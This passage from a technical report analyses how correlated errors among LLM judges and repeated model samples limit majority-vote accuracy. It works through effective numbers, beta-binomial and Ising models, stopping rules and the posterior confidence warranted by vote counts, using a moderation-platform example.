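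Wrong reference labels could account for part of the difference. If two judges are each right 95% of the time and err independently, but 3% of the labels are wrong, their measured error correlation is about 0.33. This is because both judges usually give the right answer when the label is wrong, and the scoring counts that as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran that test on the small models, whose own errors far outnumber the flipped labels. Even a few wrong labels have a larger effect on the correlation when the judges are highly accurate.

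The results on a second preference dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, are harder to explain by difficulty alone. The three strong models were right only 71% of the time, and their correlation was 0.60. If hard items at worst reduced voters to independent guessing between two answers, the correlation between two voters with error rate *q* could not exceed (0.5 − *q*)/(1 − *q*). That limit is about 0.30 for these models, half the measured value. On some preference pairs, the models must therefore usually disagree with the reference label, either because they share a misconception or because the label is questionable. The limit is 0.29 for voters who are wrong 30% of the time, so if the platform's nine voters have a correlation of 0.39, there must be posts on which they are usually wrong.

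Judges of different types may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the errors of language models correlate with those of two products of another kind, called decision models. It lists literal reading, unstated conventions, shared training and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but concludes that its data cannot separate them.

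Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models and instead measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, against the 33% expected if each picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against an expected 12.7%. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models sharing a developer.

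These percentages cannot be compared with Kohli's *φ*. Two models that are seldom wrong on the same question, but give the same wrong answer whenever they are, would score high on Kim and colleagues' measure and low on *φ*. When there are only two possible answers, as on the platform, two wrong voters always agree, so Kim and colleagues' measure is 100% for every committee. With three or more possible answers, it shows how far the mistakes are spread over different wrong answers, which *φ* does not.

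Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on 1,000 items from each of the datasets Kohli had used. By Kohli's measure, the effective numbers were 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, all lower than for Kohli's nine models. The formula implies average correlations of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48.

Li and colleagues also used two measures of their own, which do not assume a single correct label. If 60% of annotators choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, votes for the second and third labels count as the same error under Kohli's measure. Li and colleagues' first measure compares the models' vote shares with the annotators' shares. The 32 models came as close to the human shares as about 2.3 randomly chosen annotators would on MNLI, about 3.8 on SNLI and about 3.4 on AlphaNLI. The second measure depends only on how varied the models' deviations from the human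 shares are, and it gives 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 for the same datasets. Kohli's measure is the relevant one for a platform that needs one correct label, while the comparison of vote shares suits someone who wants to know how divided people would be.

A committee with a higher effective number is not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between strong and small models on RewardBench. A mixed committee of six strong and five small models had an effective number of 3.83, compared with 1.41 for a committee of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. But the mixed committee's majority was right less often than the three-model committee's, on 91.5% of the pairs rather than 93.3%.

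### The limit on adding voters

Under Condorcet's assumptions, a large enough committee of competent voters is almost never wrong. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show how correlation removes that guarantee. In their model, each voter *j* has an unobserved score on each item:

*Z*ⱼ = √*ρ* · *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *ξ*ⱼ

Here *U* is a common factor that affects every voter on the item, and *ξ*ⱼ affects only voter *j*. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and *ρ* is the latent correlation between two voters' scores. A voter errs when their score falls below a fixed cut-off. For voters who are wrong 30% of the time, the cut-off is −0.524, because 30% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value.

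As the committee grows, the individual influences average out, but every voter still has the same *U*. More than half of an unlimited committee is wrong whenever √*ρ* · *U* falls below −0.524. With *ρ* = 0.39, this happens when *U* is below about −0.84, which is 20% of the time. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and *q* for each voter's error rate, the lowest error rate that any number of voters can reach is

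Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*)/√*ρ*)

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the votes can beat this limit. Nine independent voters with the same competence would be wrong about 10% of the time, half as often as the correlated committee with unlimited voters.

The latent correlation describes continuous scores that nobody observes, whereas *φ* describes whether the answers were right or wrong. Reducing a score to right or wrong discards information, so *φ* is smaller. At a 30% error rate, a latent correlation of 0.39 corresponds to a *φ* of about 0.24. If the nine voters' measured *φ* is 0.39 at the same error rate, the latent correlation is about 0.6, and a committee of unlimited size would be wrong about 25% of the time. Putting the measured 0.39 directly into the formula would give 20%, which is too low.

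To make the conversion, Turkmen and colleagues find the latent correlation that reproduces the observed rate at which two models are wrong together. The average for twelve models answering medical questions was 0.55. For voters who are wrong 25% of the time, that corresponds to a *φ* of about 0.35, which is close to Kohli's 0.39.

The limit also depends on the pattern of the voters' shared errors. If voters guess on half of the posts and are right 90% of the time on the rest, the error rate of their combined vote approaches 25% as more voters are added. If they instead share a misconception about one-fifth of the posts, it approaches 20%. In both cases *φ* is 0.19, for which the common-factor model gives a limit of about 17%.

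Adding more voters of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below the limit, so Turkmen and colleagues looked for better combinations of voters. Their method adds one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers add the most new information about the correct label. On the medical questions, the best committee had five models and was wrong 16.3% of the time. Choosing models by accuracy alone gave an error rate of 17.0%, and the most accurate single model had an error rate of about 17%.

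## What does agreement among repeated answers from one model show?

The cheapest committee is one language model that answers the same question several times. Self-consistency, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, selects the most common final answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) explains that the method assumes several lines of reasoning can lead to the one correct answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers.

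If the model, prompt and question stay the same, every sample comes from the same probability distribution, and the samples are independent given the question, like repeated rolls of one loaded die. Taking more samples therefore gives a better estimate of which answer the model gives most often, but it doesn't show whether that answer is true.

Across many questions, the samples are still correlated, because some questions are harder for the model than others.

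### Questions the model usually gets right or wrong

Suppose the platform replaces its nine voters with nine samples from one model. Each sample is right 80% of the time on five-sixths of the posts and 20% of the time on the rest. Average competence is still 70%, and the correlation between two samples' errors is about 0.24.

| Votes | Majority correct, 80% posts | Majority correct, 20% posts | All posts |
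|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 79.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 82.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 83.3% |

Voting makes the model almost always right on the posts it usually gets right, and almost always wrong on the others. Overall accuracy rises because the posts it gets right 80% of the time are more common, but accuracy cannot exceed 83.3%, their share of all posts. If both kinds of post were equally common, accuracy would stay at 50% however many votes the platform took.

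The posterior reaches the same ceiling. With two equally likely labels, a 7–2 vote and a 9–0 vote are each right with probability 83.3%. The remaining doubt is about which kind of post this is, and the votes don't show that, because each of these results is as common on one kind as on the other.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote with less than half of the samples if the mistakes are spread over different answers. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, calculate an example with 16 samples, each with a 30% chance of being correct, a 60% chance of being wrong and a 10% chance of containing no usable answer. The vote is right 7.4% of the time if every mistake is the same wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time if the mistakes are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers.

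Li and Li also spread a real model's mistakes across different wrong answers. They gave Qwen3.5-4B a word-sorting task and reordered the input on each call. Accuracy after voting rose by 21.1 percentage points, while the accuracy of single samples hardly changed. The platform could not gain in this way because it has only two labels.

### Repeated votes on rubric checks

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) observed both effects of voting in one model. They asked language models whether a piece of work met a single written requirement, called a rubric, and compared the verdicts with human labels. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, judged each rubric in a sample of coding tasks nine times. The researchers then split the rubrics into those where most of the nine verdicts were right (80.2%) and those where most were wrong (19.8%).

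On the rubrics the model usually got wrong, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 6.5% with three votes, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0% with nine. On the other rubrics, seven votes were right 99.6% of the time.

The fall to exactly zero follows from how Peng and colleagues sorted the rubrics. They put a rubric in the poor group if most of its nine verdicts were wrong, so the majority verdict in that group is always wrong. The group also includes some rubrics that the model would get right slightly more than half the time if it gave many more verdicts. The 10.5% is more informative because it shows that the model's verdicts on these rubrics were usually not near-ties, but the group contains only about 33 rubrics.

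The model's overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine. The score gives equal weight to met and failed requirements, but only 17% of the coding rubrics in the full benchmark were failures, so a few changed verdicts can move it a lot. The other five models gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points from nine votes on the coding tasks. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes, since most of the improvement came by then.

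### A settled majority can still be wrong

A platform that pays for each sample may want to stop once more samples are unlikely to change the majority. To decide when to stop, it needs the probability that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often, which differs from the probability that the answer is correct. In the example with 80% and 20% posts, a 7–2 vote gives odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, that the leading label is the model's most common answer. This is a probability of 99.9%, but the probability that the label is correct is only 83.3%.

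The two probabilities are easy to confuse because the same calculation can produce either. Suppose the platform knows nothing about the model and treats every probability of answering "banned" as equally likely. After a 7–2 vote for a ban, there is a 94.5% chance that "banned" is the model's most common answer. Romeijn and Atkinson calculated the same 94.5% for voters of unknown competence, but as the probability that the majority is correct. They assumed that voters are right more than half the time, which makes the most common answer the correct one. That assumption fails on posts that the model usually gets wrong.

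*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) turns the first probability into a stopping rule. After each sample, the method calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the samples support the hypothesis that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often. Sampling stops when the factor reaches a chosen value or the budget runs out. The calculation leaves some probability for answers that have not yet appeared, because the possible answers to an open question are not known in advance. For GPT-OSS-20B on a set of mathematics problems, the method needed an average of three samples to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten to match that of a fixed hundred.

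Komiyama and colleagues also estimated how accurate the majority answer would be with unlimited samples. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it would be right 90.0% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% of the time for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Voting helped GPT-OSS-20B, since a randomly chosen answer was right about 76% of the time and the majority of five was right about 85% of the time. But even with unlimited samples, the majority would be wrong on 10% of the problems for GPT-OSS-20B and 27% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2.

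Combining the two models raised the limit to 93.3%. Adding a second model can change a majority that more samples from the first cannot. Choosing the weights in advance is less reliable. When Komiyama and colleagues chose weights on the 2024 problems and applied them to the 2025 ones, the combination matched or beat its best single model in 106 of 165 trios.

Li and Li use a stricter stopping rule, which waits until the remaining votes cannot change the winner. With nine votes and two labels, this happens once one label has five votes. With a budget of 16 calls, the rule saved 28–30% of them and gave the same final answers as using all 16. Li and Li note that the chosen answer may still be wrong.

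Stopping a vote early doesn't change the winner, but it leaves the final count unknown. A vote that stops at 5–0 might have ended 9–0 or 5–4. A platform that stops votes early should build its reliability table from votes that stopped in the same way.

Drawing more samples can also produce the correct answer without that answer winning the vote. Li and Li examined public samples from Llama-3-70B on mathematics problems. When the number of samples rose from 16 to 1,024, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 80.0% to 95.2%, but accuracy after voting stayed near 60%.

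### How well agreement predicted correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026) measures the link between agreement and correctness on 265,000 samples. In a graduate course, 53 participants sampled models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times on each of their assigned questions. Half of the samples were for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and the rest were for AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

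Agreement here means the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer. Its rank correlation with whether that answer was correct was 0.20–0.38 on GPQA and 0.31–0.59 on AIME. Wrong answers can vary more on AIME, which probably explains the higher correlations there.

The table gives the GPQA results. The study tested GPT-4.1-mini in several comparisons; the row without step-by-step reasoning uses the same questions as GPT-4.1.

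| Model | Average agreement | Majority correct | Rank correlation | Answers with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but not the most accurate. Accepting only answers with agreement of at least 0.8 would keep 77% of its answers, with a selective risk of 48%. Accepting every answer would give a selective risk of 52%, so the rule helps very little. Agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1-mini, especially when the model was prompted to reason step by step. With that prompting, the same cut-off reduced selective risk from 42% to 28% and kept 59% of answers.

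A small check on three Claude models found a similar pattern. Across 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each, the mid-sized Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.74, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The larger Opus's answers agreed with each other more often, but its correlation was 0.44 and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap.

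The course participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. In a repeat on 48 questions with recorded versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did, although the two models were equally accurate. The rank correlations were 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1-mini, too close to show that agreement was less informative for GPT-4.1. The study did not test models trained to reason at length, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so applying these error rates to current models would require a new test.

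Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. On only 56% of 48 test questions was GPT-4.1's majority answer the same option in the original order and two shuffled orders. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was 35%. If the options are in the same order for every sample, a model's preference for a position can look like confidence in an answer.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped at consensus needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same majority error rate of 60.3%.

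*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to test whether independent samples could explain so much agreement on wrong answers. Several participants had sampled the same questions, so for each set of 50 samples, Zhang and colleagues could estimate the model's answer probabilities from the other sets on that question. They used these probabilities to simulate independent votes, then compared simulated and real agreement in cases where the majority was wrong.

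In the GPT-4.1 data, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. It reproduced nearly all of the agreement for five open-weight models that Zhang and colleagues sampled under one fixed procedure. The participants' different prompts may explain the rest of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 data, because allowing the probabilities to vary between sets more than covered the gap. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the model from that of the sampling procedure. Still, a stable tendency to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question is enough to explain most of the agreement on wrong answers.

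### What two samples per labelled question show

A platform that knows the correct answers can learn something about these stable mistakes from only two samples per question. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how to do this for a yes-or-no task. The share of correct samples gives the average competence *p*. Combined with *p*, the share of questions on which both samples are right gives *ρ*, the correlation between two samples on the same question. *ρ* is the phi coefficient for two voters with the same error rate.

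A correlation of 0 means that the model has the same chance of being right on every question. A correlation of 1 means that it is always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, so voting changes nothing. Telling these cases apart requires more than one sample per question.

In between, the pairs limit how accurate a majority of three can be. With *s* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*), its accuracy lies between

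*p* + *s*[2*p*(1 − *ρ*) − 1] and *p* + *s*[2*p* + 2*ρ*(1 − *p*) − 1]

With *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.39, both samples are right on 57% of posts, exactly one is right on 26%, and both are wrong on 17%. A majority of three is then right between 68.1% and 78.1% of the time, so voting could help or slightly hurt. With unlimited votes, Liu's bounds widen to 44% and 96%.

The range is wide because very different models can produce the same pairs. The table compares the two cases that give the lowest and highest accuracy for three votes. Its last column assumes that the labels are equally likely and that the model is equally accurate on both.

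| How the model performs | Three votes | Unlimited votes | Posterior after a 7–2 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 48% of posts; right 43% of the time on the rest | 68.1% | 48% | 0.19 |
| Always wrong on 14% of posts; right 82% of the time on the rest | 78.1% | 86% | 0.999 |

If *p* is above one half, three votes are certain to beat one when *ρ* is less than 1 − 1/(2*p*), which is 0.29 for a competence of 0.7. This is equivalent to pairs with exactly one correct sample being more than twice as common as pairs with none. Both conditions apply to the true rates, so a platform that estimates them must allow for sampling error.

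Liu tested the bounds on two classification tasks, varying the models' temperature, which controls randomness. At a low temperature, two samples from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on only 51 of 8,192 questions. When they agreed, they were wrong 15.6% of the time. With so little disagreement, the bounds limit the gain from three votes to less than half a percentage point.

At a high temperature, the pairs gave lower bounds on the gain from voting of 0.70 points for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.72 for Phi-4-mini, at a joint confidence level of 95%. A third sample on 1,024 of the questions in each test showed actual gains of 3.2 and 4.7 points. But Phi-4-mini's procedure also varied the wording of the question. Voting among three samples under that procedure was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a single sample with a direct question, so voting recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the added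 randomness.

The bounds require the samples to be independent given the question, which can fail if the system reuses earlier results or lets one answer influence the next. They also bound the accuracy of majority voting across many questions, not the confidence that a particular vote deserves. Two samples per question leave that confidence almost undetermined for a 7–2 vote, since the posterior could be 0.19 or 0.999. To estimate it, a platform needs more samples per labelled question or an assumption about how competence varies between questions, such as the beta-binomial model's.

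## How does a correlation model turn a vote count into a probability?

To turn a 7–2 vote into a single posterior, the platform has to assume how the voters' chance of being right varies from item to item. A standard choice is the beta-binomial model, whose two parameters can be calculated directly from the competence and the correlation.

### The beta-binomial model

The model first gives each post its own value of *θ*, the chance that any one voter is right about it. The nine voters then answer independently, each with probability *θ* of being right. A high *θ* tends to produce a large majority for the right answer, and a low *θ* a large majority for a wrong one. Because the voters share a *θ* that varies between posts and that the platform doesn't know, their errors are correlated across many posts.

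The values of *θ* follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, derive both numbers from quantities that an analyst can measure. The average of *θ* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which must equal the competence *p*. Two voters on the same post have only *θ* in common, so the covariance of their results is the variance of *θ*, which is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*a* + *b* + 1). Dividing by the variance of one voter's result, *p*(1 − *p*), gives the correlation: *ρ* = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Solving for *a* and *b* gives:

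*a* = *p*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*

With *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.39, *a* is about 1.095 and *b* is about 0.469. *θ* is then above 0.9 on 36% of posts and below 0.5 on 25%, where the voters are more likely to be wrong than right.

The probability that exactly *k* of *n* voters are right is:

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + *a*, *n* − *k* + *b*) / B(*a*, *b*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes.

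Suppose that the two labels are equally likely beforehand and that the voters are equally good on both kinds of post. A 7–2 vote for a ban can arise in two ways. Either the post breaks the rule and seven voters are right, or the post is allowed and only two are right. The posterior is the first probability as a share of the two together:

posterior = P(*k*) / [P(*k*) + P(*n* − *k*)]

Exactly seven voters are right on 10.8% of posts and exactly two on 5.2%, so the posterior is 10.8/16.0, or about 0.67. The table shows the same calculation for every possible vote.

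| Vote | Posterior, independent | Posterior, correlation 0.39 | Share of items, independent | Share of items, correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| 6–3 | 0.927 | 0.60 | 28.8% | 14.6% |
| 7–2 | 0.986 | 0.67 | 27.1% | 16.0% |
| 8–1 | 0.997 | 0.76 | 15.6% | 19.5% |
| 9–0 | 0.9995 | 0.89 | 4.0% | 35.9% |

Correlation makes lopsided votes more common and less reliable. If the platform applied the independent column to this correlated committee, it would accept every vote from 6–3 upwards, or 86% of posts. It would expect fewer than 2% of the accepted labels to be wrong, but 23% would be. With the correlated column, it would accept only 8–1 and 9–0 votes, or 55% of posts, and 16% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

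The posterior odds can also be written as a product:

posterior odds = the product of (*a* + *j*)/(*b* + *j*) for *j* from *n* − *k* to *k* − 1

Each vote of the margin contributes one factor, as in Condorcet's formula. When voters are independent, every factor is 7/3. In the beta-binomial model, only the factor for *j* = 0 is that large, and it appears only in a unanimous vote. For a 7–2 vote, the five factors fall from 1.25 to 1.10.

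The factors shrink as *j* grows, so the same margin gives a lower posterior in a larger committee. A margin of five gives a posterior of 0.85 after a 5–0 vote, 0.67 after 7–2 and 0.58 after 12–7. In a very large committee, the posterior depends only on the vote share *v*, and the odds approach (*v*/(1 − *v*)) raised to the power *a* − *b*. With a share of 7/9, the posterior therefore never exceeds 0.69, however many voters there are. Independent voters would need six unanimous votes to reach 99% confidence, while the correlated committee would need about 520.

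Adding voters does little for overall accuracy either. The majority of nine voters is right on 73.7% of posts, compared with 70% for one voter and 90.1% for a majority of nine independent voters. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) proves that, with beta-distributed competence, majority accuracy approaches the probability that *θ* is at least one half as voters are added. Here that limit is 74.8%.

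A 7–2 vote would give a posterior of 0.90 if the correlation were 0.1 and 0.81 if it were 0.2, and the posterior would fall below the platform's 75% threshold at a correlation of about 0.27. An 8–1 vote passes narrowly at a correlation of 0.39 and would fail at about 0.41. A small error in the measured correlation can therefore change which votes the platform accepts.

An unequal prior multiplies the odds, as in Condorcet's formula. If one post in a hundred breaks the rule, a 9–0 vote for a ban has about a 7% chance of being right, compared with 95% if the voters were independent.

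Voters may also judge one kind of post more accurately than the other. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) handles this with a separate beta distribution for each true label and the same correlation for both. Suppose voters recognise 80% of the posts that break the rule and 60% of those that are allowed. With equal priors and a correlation of 0.39, a 7–2 vote for a ban gives a posterior probability of 0.56 that the post breaks the rule, while a 7–2 vote for "allowed" gives a posterior probability of 0.77 that it is allowed. If the voters' errors were independent, these probabilities would be 0.93 and 0.998.

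Zhang and Martinez also show that leaving out the correlation term can make error rates look too low. Seven open-weight models each judged ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On the test set with half correct and half incorrect answers, the correlation between two judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. They then estimated the models' error rates from the votes alone, first assuming independence. The estimated total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) was too low in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, with a median shortfall of 0.31. Correlated votes produce many counts at or near 0 and 10, and if votes were independent, such agreement would be likely only if the voters rarely erred. The beta-binomial version, which includes the correlation term, was too low in 26 of the 42 combinations, with a median error of 0.13.

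At a correlation of 0.8, which two of the seven models roughly matched, agreement adds very little. Nine unanimous voters with a competence of 0.7 would give a posterior of only 0.75.

### Shrinking the margin

A shortcut avoids the beta distribution. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.39 have an effective number of about 2.2, so one could multiply the margin by 2.2/9 and put the result into Condorcet's formula. A 7–2 vote would then count as a margin of about 1.2 instead of 5. For votes of 5–4, 6–3, 7–2, 8–1 and 9–0, the shortcut gives posteriors of 0.55, 0.65, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.86.

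These figures are much closer to the beta-binomial column than to the independent one, but they are too high for every divided vote and too low for a unanimous one. With a threshold of 0.75, the shortcut happens to accept the same votes as the full model, but at 0.80 it would also accept 8–1 votes, whose beta-binomial posterior is only 0.76.

The effective number reflects only the variance of the vote share, but the posterior for a 7–2 vote depends on how often exactly seven voters are right compared with how often exactly two are. Two distributions can have the same variance but differ in this ratio. In the shortcut, each step down the table multiplies the odds by about 1.5. In the beta-binomial model, the step from 5–4 to 6–3 multiplies them by 1.3, and the step from 8–1 to 9–0 multiplies them by 2.5.

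The gap widens in larger committees. For a unanimous vote of 100, the shortcut gives 0.89 and the beta-binomial model gives 0.97. The effective number cannot exceed about 2.6, so the shortcut stays below 0.90 for any number of voters.

### Dependence between pairs of voters

The beta-binomial model treats all voters alike. A real committee might contain two models from one company that nearly always agree and a third that often differs from both. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe such committees with an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. Write *J*ⱼ = 1 if voter *j* votes for a ban and 0 otherwise. For a post with a given true label, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to:

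exp( Σ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ )

The first sum runs over voters and the second over pairs of voters. The number *h*ⱼ sets voter *j*'s own tendency to vote for a ban. The coupling *W*ⱼₖ is positive if voters *j* and *k* vote for a ban together more often than their separate tendencies would produce, and negative if less often.

To get the posterior, the platform compares the probability of the observed votes under each possible true label. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the pairwise terms cancel, and the log-odds are a constant plus a fixed weight for each vote for a ban. The best rule is therefore still a weighted vote, but the weights differ from those that each voter's accuracy would suggest.

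Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges, in which judges 1 and 3 usually agree and judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judges 2 and 3 vote for label 1 and judge 1 votes for label 0. The correct posterior for label 1 is 3.8%, but a calculation that uses each judge's true error rates and assumes independence gives 96.8%. That calculation also gives judge 2's vote a weight with the wrong sign, about +3.1 instead of −2.1. The example shows how large the error can be, not how common it is. This pattern of votes would appear on only about one item in 400, and two of the three judges are wrong more often than right.

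When all voters are interchangeable, symmetric and equally coupled under both labels, the weighted vote is just the margin. Each additional vote of margin multiplies the odds by the same factor, as in the shortcut. For nine voters with a competence of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.39, that factor is 1.21, close to the shortcut's 1.23. The shortcut therefore has the right form for this kind of dependence, but not for the beta-binomial kind.

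Balasubramanian and colleagues explain that pairwise couplings reproduce the effect of a common factor almost exactly if the factor affects all the voters only weakly. If it affects them strongly, the model also needs terms for groups of three or more voters.

#### When the couplings depend on the true label

If the couplings differ between the two labels, the pairwise terms no longer cancel, and no weighted vote is optimal in general. The strength of the voters' agreement is then evidence, separate from which label they agree on.

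Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring this can cause errors that persist no matter how many voters there are. In their theorem, voters are weakly coupled on one of two kinds of item and strongly coupled on the other. On the strongly coupled kind, nearly all voters vote the same way, usually for the right label but sometimes for the wrong one.

The following numbers satisfy the theorem's conditions. Voters are right 70% of the time on allowed posts and 67% of the time on posts that break the rule. In a very large committee, about 30% of the votes on an allowed post are for a ban. For a post that breaks the rule, the share is 93% with probability 0.7 and 7% with probability 0.3. A method that assumes independent votes takes a 7% share as overwhelming evidence that the post is allowed, so it misses the 30% of rule-breaking posts that get this share. The best method uses the size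 of the majority. A 93% majority in either direction means that the post breaks the rule, because allowed posts produce only 70% majorities. This method's error rate falls to zero as the committee grows.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the voters are interchangeable, their number grows without limit, and whoever combines the votes knows how the couplings differ between the labels. The theorem also requires that a large but mistaken majority be more lopsided than the ordinary majority on items with the other label. If the two were equally lopsided, no rule could distinguish them using the votes alone.

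Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with ten language models as judges. The simple majority rule needs no fitting, and they fitted all the other rules without the correct labels.

| Accuracy | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Correctness of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
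| Ising, same couplings for both labels | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising, separate couplings | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Modelling the couplings raised accuracy by about 7 to 9 points over the weighted vote. Letting the couplings differ by label added about one point on two tasks and nothing on the third, so most of the benefit came from correcting the weights. The theorem would suggest the largest gain on the third task, because the estimated couplings there were almost four times as strong on correct summaries as on incorrect ones.

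These results measure only how often the chosen label was right, but the platform also needs trustworthy probabilities. The number of parameters is another obstacle. Nine voters form 36 pairs, so a separate coupling for each pair under each label requires 72 parameters, compared with a single correlation in the beta-binomial model.

### Wrong votes that scatter or coincide

When there are more than two possible answers, voters who are wrong on the same item may still choose different answers, and their shared failure then harms the posterior less.

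Suppose there are *L* possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and the number of correct votes follows the beta-binomial model. If each mistaken voter picks one of the *L* − 1 wrong answers at random, the posterior for an answer with *v* votes is proportional to:

B(*v* + *a*, *n* − *v* + *b*) × (*L* − 1)ᵛ

The second term raises the confidence when voters agree. If there are three possible answers and seven mistaken voters choose at random between the two wrong ones, they all pick the same one only 2 times in 128.

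At the other extreme, each item has one tempting wrong answer that attracts every mistaken vote, so the third answer gets no votes. The table shows both extremes and a case in between, for nine voters with a competence of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.39. The platform does not know which wrong answer is the tempting one.

| Mistaken votes that go to the tempting answer | Posterior after 7–2–0 | Posterior after 9–0–0 |
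|---|---|---|
| 50% (no answer is more tempting) | 0.89 | 0.9995 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The error correlation is 0.39 in every row because it measures only whether voters are wrong on the same questions. Whether a 7–2 vote clears the platform's 75% threshold depends on how the wrong votes are spread across the possible answers. A committee that answers open questions should therefore also measure how often two mistaken voters give the same answer.

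Kohli's nine models, choosing among three labels, fell between the extremes. They all missed 51 items and agreed on the same wrong label for 29 of them. If they had agreed on all 51, unanimous answers would have been right 85% of the time instead of 91%.

Yu and colleagues point out that, however the voters depend on one another, the most common answer is right at least as often when mistaken votes scatter across several wrong answers as when they all go to a single rival. The two-answer calculation is therefore a cautious estimate of a committee's overall accuracy.

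### What the average correlation leaves open

Yu and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model on school mathematics problems, with 32 samples per problem from each of three small language models. They counted a problem as solved if more than half of the samples were right. Qwen2.5-7B solved 81.9% of the problems, Llama-3.1-8B 79.3% and Mistral-7B 42.4%. Predictions that treated the samples as independent were 100.0%, 99.9% and 20.6%, respectively. The beta-binomial predictions were within 1.5 percentage points of the actual results.

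Those predictions were for the same problems used to estimate competence and correlation. In a harder test, Yu and colleagues estimated both from four samples on half of the problems and predicted the result of 32 samples on the other half. The beta-binomial model's predictions were off by 3.3 to 4.8 points, compared with 18 to 24 points when assuming independence.

Predicting overall accuracy is a weak test, though, because a model can pass it and still misjudge the posterior for a particular vote. Kohli's counts allow a closer check. With the panel's average competence of 67.5% and correlation of 0.391, the beta-binomial model predicts that all nine models will be right on 288 of the 1,000 items and all wrong on 47. The actual numbers were 290 and 51.

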